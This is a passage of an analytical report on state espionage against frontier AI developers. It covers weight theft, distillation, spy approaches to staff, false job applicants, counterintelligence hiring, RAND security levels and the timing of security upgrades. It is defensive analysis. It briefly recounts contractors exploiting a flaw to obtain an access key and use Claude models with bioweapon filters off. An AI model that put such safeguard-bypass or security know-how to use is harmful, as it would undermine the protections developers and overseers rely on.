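The lack of a confirmed theft is only slightly reassuring, because states hide their successes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there was a 30% chance that a state had stolen a leading developer's weights by now, and that such a theft would have become public 10% of the time. The lack of public confirmation then lowers the chance only to 28%. Even if half of such thefts became public, the chance would still be 18%. Whatever the starting figure, the lack of confirmation is weak evidence against a theft unless thefts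 usually become public.

### Whether attackers are trying harder

Much of the espionage reported in 2026 happened earlier, so the news coverage may exaggerate any increase that year. Ding copied his files in 2022 and 2023, and prosecutors charged him in 2024. His trial, acquittal, sentence and sanctions then produced four rounds of news in one year. The break-in at OpenAI's forum became public more than a year after it happened. The September advisory covered campaigns going back to 2024.

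The record shows a clear increase in only one method, distillation. According to the agencies' dates, DeepSeek was already copying in late 2024, Moonshot had started by mid-2025, and the other four companies had started by mid-2026. The models they copied from were also newer each time. By then there were more capable Chinese developers, with better American models to copy, so a real increase is quite plausible.

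But part of the increase probably comes from better detection and stricter rules. Developers look harder for distillation than they did in 2024, and they now compare accounts with one another. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate, from using its models. A foreign subsidiary that was an ordinary customer in August could therefore be breaking the rules in October without changing what it did.

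The accusers also had reasons to publish, since American developers want the government to restrict their Chinese competitors and the Trump administration was negotiating with Beijing. These motives don't make the accusations false, and the accounts of three developers and three agencies broadly agree. But the agencies probably relied on the developers for much of their data, so their accounts are only partly independent confirmation.

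Rival companies have therefore very likely put more effort into copying American models as those models improved. There is no comparable evidence about states trying to steal the models' weights. The public record contains no confirmed thefts from which to measure a trend, and failed attempts, such as approaches to staff or false job applications, seldom become public.

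## Signs that a developer has become a priority target

An AI developer's security staff see many more attacks than the public does, but most are poor evidence of how much any state wants the company's models. Every large technology company gets phishing emails, automated scans for unpatched software and messages from fake recruiters. The staff have to pick out the few events that would be rare unless an intelligence service had made the company a priority.

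A sign is useful if it appears much more often at priority targets than at other technology companies. How alarming it is matters less. For example, a ransomware attack can shut a company down for a week, but it is a weak sign because criminals also attack hospitals and schools this way.

### Which signs discriminate best

Nobody has published data on how often each sign appears at priority targets and elsewhere, so the ranking below is a judgment.

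| Rank | Sign | Why other companies seldom see it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A government warning about a specific threat to the company | The government may know the attacker's orders | A mistaken source |
| 2 | Tools built for that company alone | The attacker can't reuse them | Other victims have not reported the same tool |
| 3 | Several routes tried together | It takes different kinds of specialists and someone to coordinate them | Unrelated attacks in the same month |
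| 4 | Return after eviction | An opportunist would move on | The intruder never fully left |
| 5 | Attacks on suppliers and homes | They require research into the company's surroundings | Criminals, activists, or interest in the supplier's other customers |
| 6 | Patient approaches to named staff | They take weeks or months of work on one person | Real recruiters, fraud or ordinary romance |
| 7 | Routine probing | They see it constantly | Almost anything |

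A specific warning is the strongest sign because it can draw on knowledge of what the attacker intends, while the other signs are only effects of that intention. General warnings are much weaker. Former officials told Congress in July 2026 that spies were targeting AI laboratories, Defense One reported, but that warning applied equally to every leading developer. The Chinese security minister's article about Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber was more specific, but he may have named those models only because they were famous.

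Custom tools are among the stronger signs that a developer has become a priority target. An attacker can spread the cost of an ordinary hacking tool over many targets, but a tool that works only on software a developer wrote for itself has one possible target. The attacker must want that target enough to pay the whole cost.

The third sign is easy to misread, since a company under constant attack will sometimes get a deceptive email and an approach from a fake recruiter in the same week by chance. If the email mentions something that an employee told a new acquaintance a few days earlier, the two approaches probably came from the same attacker.

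An intruder's return after eviction is good evidence only if the developer can tell that it is the same intruder. People can also be persistent. According to Durns, the accused Russian in the Palantir case changed his car and phone number after a police report.

An attack on a supplier with hundreds of customers is weak evidence that the developer was the target, but the evidence is stronger if the intruder ignored the other customers' files. Someone who follows employees home is clearly interested in the company, but the Palantir case suggests that the aim may be unrelated to stealing a model.

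### How far a sign should move the estimate

Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers are priority targets. A developer that knows nothing else about itself should put its own chance of being one at 10%. Now suppose 30% of priority targets see a certain sign in a year, compared with 10% of the others. That makes 30 priority targets and 90 other developers, so a developer that sees the sign should raise its estimate to 30 out of 120, or 25%.

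Suppose there is a second, independent sign with the same percentages. Among developers that saw the first sign, nine of the 30 priority targets and nine of the 90 others also see the second. A developer that has seen both therefore has a 50% chance of being a priority target. This result depends heavily on the starting figure, because from 1% the same two signs would raise the chance only to about 8%.

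Signs from one campaign are not independent. A fake recruiter who writes to one engineer will probably write to others at the same company, whether or not it is a priority target. Suppose an engineer has received such a message at 120 companies, 30 of which are priority targets, so the estimate for each company is 25%. If a second engineer then gets a message at 90% of the priority targets and 80% of the others, that leaves 27 priority targets and 72 other companies, and the estimate rises only to about 27%. A developer that treated the second message as independent evidence would have raised its estimate to 50%.

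Security staff should group reports by campaign before counting them. Comparing reports with other companies also helps, because messages from a recruiter who has written to engineers at five developers are weaker evidence that any one developer is a priority target.

### Approaches to staff

*The New York Times* published the most detailed account of such approaches on December 2, 2026, based on court records and more than 20 interviews. According to IANS's summary, an engineer in Google's AI division met a woman at a New York gym who said she came from a small California town near where he grew up. She later suggested lunch near his hotel. He became suspicious and reported her, and Google's security team later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account, but that does not establish who she worked for.

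A member of the same security team estimated that suspected romantic approaches had nearly doubled over the past year. This is one person's estimate, and without published counts, readers can't judge whether the rise was due to chance. If the risk were the same in both years and there were 17 incidents in total, 11 or more would fall in the second year about 17% of the time. A rise from 6 to 11 could therefore easily be chance, but a rise from 60 to 110 almost certainly would not be.

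Staff have also become more likely to report such encounters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all issued advice in 2026, from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. OpenAI's counterintelligence training covers romantic traps, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026). In November, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. He told Congress that he did not believe she was a spy, and China denies that she was. Huang lost his job over the scandal. An engineer might now well report a conversation that would have seemed harmless a year earlier.

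Agents seldom begin by asking for secrets. In Ma (2026), *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, the former FBI operative Eric O'Neill lists subtler warning signs, such as a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive work, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep secrets. Many approaches are professional or friendly rather than romantic. InternetUA's summary of a TechCrunch article (2026) describes agents who pose as investors, large customers or headhunters, and adds that apparent friendship can work better than seduction because it arouses less suspicion.

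AI has made it easier to research a target and invent a convincing identity. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Chinese and North Korean hackers use AI to impersonate recruiters. A well-researched message is therefore a weaker sign that a developer is a priority target than it used to be. Suppose 60% of priority targets once received such messages, compared with 10% of other companies. Receiving one would then have raised the estimated probability that a developer was a priority target from 10% to 40%. If AI lets attackers send these messages to 40% of other companies, receiving one raises the estimate from 10% to only 14%.

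Attackers also approach people who don't work for AI developers. The security firm Proofpoint found that a China-aligned group posed as a former White House official and as an Anthropic employee to steal the logins of AI policy experts (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). The group may have used Anthropic's name only because policy experts would answer its messages, so the campaign is better evidence of interest in American AI policy than in Anthropic's models.

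### Applicants with false identities

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file before selling shares to the public, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026. In a later amendment, the company wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure staff after they joined. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the filing alongside a *Financial Times* investigation of how AI companies guard against spies.

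The warning about pressure on staff is weak evidence because companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, and Anthropic listed more than most. Its risk section ran to about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The statement about applicants is stronger evidence because it describes something that had already happened.

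An applicant's false name still doesn't show that a state wanted Anthropic's models. Some applicants lie about who they are to get a salary, and North Korea has placed remote workers in many kinds of companies to earn money. The job an applicant wants may reveal more than the false name. Someone who needs wages will take any paid job, while someone sent to steal the model weights might turn down better pay to join the team that handles them.

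False applicants are hard to catch once hired. Monitoring software often looks for changes in an employee's habits, such as a sudden interest in another team's files. A spy who was hostile from the start has no innocent period to compare against, as Athow and Hale (2026) point out in *A candidate who was hostile from day one never produces that baseline*.

### What counterintelligence hiring measures

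Revelio Labs, which tracks workforce data, has counted how many people AI companies hired for counterintelligence. Reuters compiled the figures and Ma repeats them.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | – | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | – | – | 16 |

Most of the salaries for these hires were between $200,000 and $500,000. A company is unlikely to pay that much for people it doesn't think it needs, so the salaries are good evidence that the developers believe the threat is growing. They may be right, since they have attack data and government briefings that outsiders lack. But the hiring reflects only the developers' belief, which a scandal at another company could also strengthen.

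Security hiring also reflects company growth. A company that doubles in size will tend to hire twice as many security staff even if the threat to each employee stays the same. Hiring rose by a factor of about 2.4 at both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, which looks more like a response to something affecting the whole industry than a sign that a state had singled out either company. With numbers this small, the match could also be a coincidence.

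Some of the jobs may have little to do with spies. The American Prospect describes an Anthropic posting for an intelligence specialist who would track terrorism, crime and activism as well as "nation-state targeting of the AI sector". Former intelligence officers may also help a developer win business. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) links the rush to hire them to the industry's interest in intelligence and Pentagon contracts as its stock-market valuations come under pressure.

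New counterintelligence staff also find more suspicious approaches, because they are hired to look for them. If a developer's counterintelligence hires and suspected incidents both double in a year, an outsider should not treat the two increases as independent signs that it has become a priority target.

### Why quiet is weak evidence of safety

The best operations leave no signs that the target can detect. Suppose a priority target has a 40% chance of noticing at least one serious sign in a given year, and any other developer has a 10% chance of a false alarm. Of the 1,000 imaginary developers, 60 priority targets and 810 others would then notice nothing that year. A developer that notices nothing should therefore lower its estimate that it is a priority target only from 10% to about 7%.

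A quiet year is stronger evidence when detection is better. If priority targets noticed something 90% of the time, a quiet year would lower the estimated chance that a developer is a priority target to about 1%. A developer can roughly estimate its own detection rate by hiring specialists to attack it without telling its security staff, although a leading state will probably be harder to detect than the specialists.

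A drop in alerts may be a sign that a developer has become a priority target. An intelligence service that decides a developer is worth its best people and tools may replace several clumsy operations with one that nobody notices. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) reports Google's finding that AI placed on a victim's network helps intruders stay hidden.

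A developer also can't infer much from the absence of a government warning. *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026) reports that companies and officials have sometimes played down or suppressed suspected spying to avoid hurting business. It describes a previously undisclosed case from the late 1980s involving a suspected Chinese operative at a company doing classified research. It also cites a report that President Trump held back information about the Nvidia case for a year for fear of damaging the company. Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against spies, but some executives call that help one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*).

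### The cost of false alarms

Serious signs are rare and their absence proves little, so a developer can sensibly act on weaker signs if doing so is cheap. Suppose a measure costs $2 million a year and would save an expected $10 million if the company is a priority target, but nothing otherwise. The measure is worth buying once the chance of that exceeds 20%. In the example where the chance started at 10%, one sign would be enough to justify buying it.

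The calculation is different for actions directed at a person. A 25% chance that a state has targeted the company doesn't mean a 25% chance that any particular employee is a spy. Some precautions restrict people who have done nothing wrong. *The New York Times* reported that companies had discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad, which would deny those employees opportunities because someone might try to seduce them.

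Foreign-born staff are at particular risk of unfair suspicion. Within a week of the arrest at OpenAI, Sexton (2026) published a commentary titled *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* Prosecutors had not charged the engineer with acting for a foreign government, and he has since pleaded not guilty. Ma reports that the Justice Department alleged that the engineer had contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but his lawyer says prosecutors have acknowledged finding no new evidence that he was a foreign agent.

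Birthplace is a poor way to find spies, even if spies are more likely than other employees to be foreign-born. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, half of them foreign-born, and five are spies, four of whom are foreign-born. A foreign-born employee then has a 0.16% chance of being a spy, compared with 0.1% for the staff as a whole. A company that watched only its foreign-born employees would be watching 2,496 innocent people and would miss the fifth spy. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who spied at Los Alamos, were both born in New York.

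A more reasonable concern is that a foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives who still live there. But that employee is a victim who needs help, and will be less likely to ask for it if the company treats foreign staff as suspects. Suppose spies approach 100 employees, half of them foreign-born, and 40% of each group report it. If fear of suspicion cuts the rate among foreign-born staff to 10%, the company receives 25 reports instead of 40. The 15 lost reports would all have come from the people a foreign state may find easiest to pressure.

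## How an adequate security level becomes obsolete

Suppose a company with SL3 trains a model that impresses a foreign government, which then orders a standard state operation at OC4. The company still has SL3 but now needs SL4. If the government makes the company one of its few top targets, the company needs SL5.

### Three ways to fall behind

Protection can stop being adequate because attackers make the developer a higher priority, because attack tools get cheaper, or because the developer's own systems grow to include more ways in.

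| Cause | What changes | Level the developer has | Level it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher attacker priority | The same attackers commit more people, time and money | Stays the same | Rises |
| Cheaper attack tools | Attackers achieve more with the same resources | Falls | Stays the same |
| Growth of the developer's systems | Attackers have more copies, staff and suppliers to choose from | Falls | Stays the same |

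Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) concludes that AI lets attackers work faster, against more parts of a network and with fewer resources. CyberScoop reports that AI agents did nearly all the work in one attack. Another intruder started with a single stolen developer token, which works like a password for software, and controlled the victim's whole cloud system about three hours later.

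States use such tools too. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* summarizes a *New York Times* report of December 4, 2026, that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaking into several agencies with an automated tool called Artex. Reuters could not confirm the report. Even if true, the report is evidence of better tools, not of greater interest in AI developers.

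Cheap attack tools are more dangerous when defenders are slow to patch their systems. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a survey in which only 15% of organizations patched the computers that run their physical equipment at least once a month. Data centers depend on similar computers for power and cooling.

Growth led to a security problem at Anthropic in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Claude models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of the problem only from an outside tip, then contained it within 90 minutes. A smaller company without such contractors would not have had this weakness.

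A developer can partly separate these causes by hiring the same outside team to attack it every year on the same budget. If the team gets in through an old system with new tools, better tools are the likely cause. If it gets in through a system that did not exist a year earlier, the cause is the company's growth. If it still can't get in, the defenses are strong enough to stop this team, but the test doesn't show whether the real attackers are now much stronger.

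Faster repairs and tighter control of contractors can restore a security level that has slipped. But they are unlikely to be enough when the attacker moves from OC3 to OC4, because RAND's SL4 list calls for twice as many independent layers of security as its SL3 list.

### The exposed period

After a government raises a developer's priority, the time during which the developer has too little protection is

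exposed period = time to notice + time to build - advance warning.

Advance warning is the time between the start of the change, such as a foreign government's decision to target the developer, and the first higher-grade attack. If a developer has 6 months of warning but needs 6 months to notice the change and another 24 to build the stronger defenses, it is exposed for 24 months.

| Month | Attacker | Developer |
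|---|---|---|
| 0 | A government raises the developer's priority and starts preparing | Has SL3 and needs SL3 |
| 6 | The first OC4 operation begins | Notices the change and starts building SL4 |
| 18 | Operations continue | Has done half the work |
| 30 | Operations continue | Reaches SL4 |

The warning does this developer little good, because it spends all six months failing to notice that anything has changed.

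If the state starts a new operation every six months and each has an independent 20% chance of beating SL3 defenses, the chance that at least one succeeds during the exposed period is 59%. Halving the period to 12 months would lower that to 36%.

Two years is also much longer than a stolen model stays useful. The leading Chinese developers are about four to eight months behind, so the model that attracted the attacker in month 0 will probably be worth little to the attacker by month 30. By then the developer will have trained better models, which the attacker can steal instead. The developer therefore has to design its protection for the models it expects to have in two years.

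The formula counts new protection as useless until the last piece is in place, which overstates the risk, because some measures, such as a second approval for access to the weights, help from the day they start. But it leaves out the danger that intruders who got in during the exposed period may still be in the network after the developer reaches SL4.

The 24-month build time is an assumption, and probably too short for SL5, which RAND did not yet think possible in 2024. Anthropic cited RAND's view that protection against states would need help from the national security community, according to *Responsible scaling policy v3*, an unofficial account of the company's 2026 policy.

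If Thiergart's guess of May 2025 and press reports from December 2026 are both right, the two leading developers have taken 19 months to get from SL2 to SL3 or close to it. At that rough pace, they would reach SL4 in mid-2028 and SL5 in early 2030. A developer whose attacker went straight from OC3 to OC5 would need 38 months to build SL5 security and, with the same notice and warning, would be exposed for that long. Even these estimates may be too optimistic, because RAND's lists of security measures get much longer at the highest levels.

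### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report.

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what they need against a country like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories could do a lot more and should "frankly be required to" (both quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

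Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports this reply but none from OpenAI, which did not immediately respond to Reuters either.

Anthropic can reasonably dispute the exact level. An assessor without inside access has to guess who can read the weights and how quickly the company would notice a theft, so the difference between SL3 and just below it may not mean much. On the day of the report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for giving independent evaluators access to developers' internal systems. He was talking about models' abilities and safety measures, but the same kind of access could settle disputes about security.

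Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report, as Faisal describes it, that security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough. It put sophisticated insiders, and states that use novel chains of previously unknown flaws, "out of scope" for current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer could meet that bar and that it was investing heavily to get there.

This admission is consistent with the newspaper's account, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, but it doesn't prove the account. The insider in RAND's OC3 grade has less expertise than the grade's professional hackers, so a company might stop that insider and still fail to stop a sophisticated one.

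The admission also suggests that the shortfall had lasted for some time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about 15 months before the risk report. If the company's judgment applies to that whole period, its most capable models had less protection than it thought they needed for at least 15 months.

The news came two days after the NSA warned about the encryption weaknesses that AI companies had found. A foreign intelligence service could have learned within one week that the two companies held unusually valuable secrets and that former American security officials thought the companies' defenses were weak.

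### Whether safety frameworks count attacker interest

Most of the rules developers use to decide when to improve security depend on what a model can do. In its 2025 report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic explained that it used capability thresholds to decide when to upgrade a model's protections. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still starts from capability, but it separates the company's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

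| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Security recommended for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to design new ones | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Roughly SL4 |
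| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Research ambitious defenses against the best-resourced attackers | Roughly SL4 |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) addresses attackers' capability and intentions mainly in its industry recommendations, which Anthropic does not promise to meet alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company also dropped an earlier commitment to pause development if it could not implement the required protections in time, though it did not lower any existing protections.

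Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also tied security to capability. It recommended roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, because a thief with enough computing power, such as a well-resourced state, could use such a model to reach much more dangerous capabilities. This reasoning is based on what an attacker could do with the model, but a state that could use it would not necessarily be willing to spend $1 billion to steal it.

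Attacker interest can rise while a model's capability stays the same. For example, a developer's lead might grow from three months to nine because its rivals run short of chips. By the earlier formula, at one point of progress a month, the value of one theft would rise from 4.5 to 40.5 point-months. A purely capability-based framework would require no extra security unless the developer's models had also crossed a new capability threshold. Capability is still a sensible starting point for security standards, because developers can test it and more capable models usually attract more interest. But each standard has to be good enough for the highest level of attacker interest that may arise before the next threshold.

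Anthropic's policy contains one rule that depends on the company's position relative to competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer has a significant lead.

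The rule seems to assume that a leader has time to wait. It would also require better protection when theft is most attractive. But a developer could have a large lead and face a determined attacker long before its models can replace its entire research staff.

### RAND's conditional levels for algorithmic insights

Under the RAND framework by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a developer needs to protect its algorithmic insights at the level meant for the grade of attacker it expects. A developer that now expects OC4 instead of OC3 can see which protections to add without waiting for its next model to cross a capability threshold.

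A developer's judgment of its attacker can become outdated even if the security levels themselves do not. A company may also choose different levels for different secrets, such as level 2 for a minor training improvement and level 4 for a method that would let a rival match its best model with half the chips.

Upgrading protection late is especially risky for insights. If 200 people learned an idea while the company was at level 2, they will still know it after the company adopts a stricter rule. The rule can limit access to the code and later improvements, but the original idea may leak for as long as it remains useful. Model weights are easier to protect late, because the developer can delete spare copies and will eventually replace the model.

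These approaches work best together. Capability tests can set a minimum security level, and an estimate of the attacker can justify going above it. The minimum would apply even if the developer thought foreign governments were unlikely to attack.

### Ways to shorten the exposure

A developer can do some of the work before anyone knows whether a stronger attacker will come. If design and supplier checks take 9 of the 24 months of building, finishing them in advance leaves only 15 months of work when the threat changes.

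| Response | Time to notice | Time to build | Warning | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 24 | 6 | 24 |
| Review triggers | 1 | 24 | 6 | 19 |
| A government briefing in month 0 | 0 | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| Design work done early | 6 | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| Briefing and early design | 0 | 15 | 6 | 9 |

Review triggers are events that require a developer to reassess its attackers immediately. Good candidates are a new defense contract, a clearly widened lead, a decision to withhold a dangerous model, a new restriction on foreign access, and a specific government warning. The triggers keep the developer from waiting for its next scheduled review, though they don't prove that a state has become more interested.

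That wait can be long. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report can describe the situation as it was up to 30 days earlier. The August report covered events up to July 15 (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). A change just after the cutoff could therefore take about seven months to appear in a published report, although security staff might react sooner.

Anthropic also publishes extra analyses between reports when a new model poses significantly greater risks, but a foreign government deciding that Anthropic's models are more strategically valuable would not trigger one. The company's policy requires a designated officer to review major contracts, so Anthropic could easily add a question about whether a contract makes it a more attractive target.

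A briefing could help even more than triggers, because intelligence agencies may know about a foreign government's decision before any attack begins. Rosen argued that developers would benefit from classified threat assessments and the government's specialist expertise. The government could provide both through the partnerships under NSPM-11, but only to companies that want them.

Reducing the number of copies of the weights is quicker than building SL4. If a model is stored at ten sites and each has an independent 2% chance of having it stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 18%. With four sites it is about 8%. Using fewer sites also means less capacity for customers and more disruption when a site fails.

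Some copies of a model's weights are in other companies' data centers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google could extract Claude's weights without too much difficulty. The post acknowledges that either company would be taking a great business and reputational risk, which makes deliberate theft by either one unlikely. A state that recruited an employee of either company would have much less to lose.

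Theft becomes less likely when it is less rewarding, even if the defenses stay the same. In the contest model, when the developer's defense effort is 100, cutting the value of the stolen model from 1,000 to 250 lowers the chance of theft from 68% to 37%. Quadrupling the defense effort instead would lower the chance by the same amount.

A developer can reduce this value by selling governments reliable access to a model they might otherwise steal, but this can conflict with keeping dangerous abilities from them. An international agreement could also help. Anthropic suggests that developers bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. Such a regime would need better verification than the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi.

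### The cost of preparing too early

Strong security slows research. Rosen lists steps the companies would have to take, including isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving employees less access to sensitive information. Anthropic's 2024 plans for ASL-3 already limited employees to temporary access to weights, which required a stated reason and a colleague's approval. If such steps take 20 minutes of a researcher's eight-hour day, that is about 4% of the working time.

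SL4 or SL5 would probably slow a developer more than lower security levels would, but nobody has published a good measurement of how much. A 10% slowdown over two years would set the developer back about 2.4 months. A six-month lead would shrink to 3.6 months, assuming rivals kept their pace.

The best argument against defending against the most capable attackers too early is that a careful developer may lose its lead to a careless one. Spies would then steal the best model from a company with weaker protection, and the careful company would have less money and influence. Anthropic makes a similar argument about safety measures in general, saying that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Protection built early may also not fit the attackers or data centers that exist by the time it is needed.

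This argument is convincing for a small developer. In the earlier example, shortening the exposed period from 24 to 12 months reduces the chance of a successful theft by 23 percentage points. If a theft would cost $1 billion, that reduction is worth about $230 million, but only if a state becomes more interested. If starting early costs an extra $50 million, it pays off when the chance of increased state interest exceeds about 22%. A company with an unremarkable model could reasonably put that chance at 2% and rely on review triggers.

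OpenAI and Anthropic should already be building SL4, because China's intelligence chief has named models from both companies and SL3 does not protect them from even a standard state operation. Building all of SL5 now is harder to justify, because nobody knows whether it would work or how much research it would prevent. They can still start on the parts that take longest, such as isolated facilities and trusted suppliers, and postpone the restrictions that slow researchers most until the threat justifies them.
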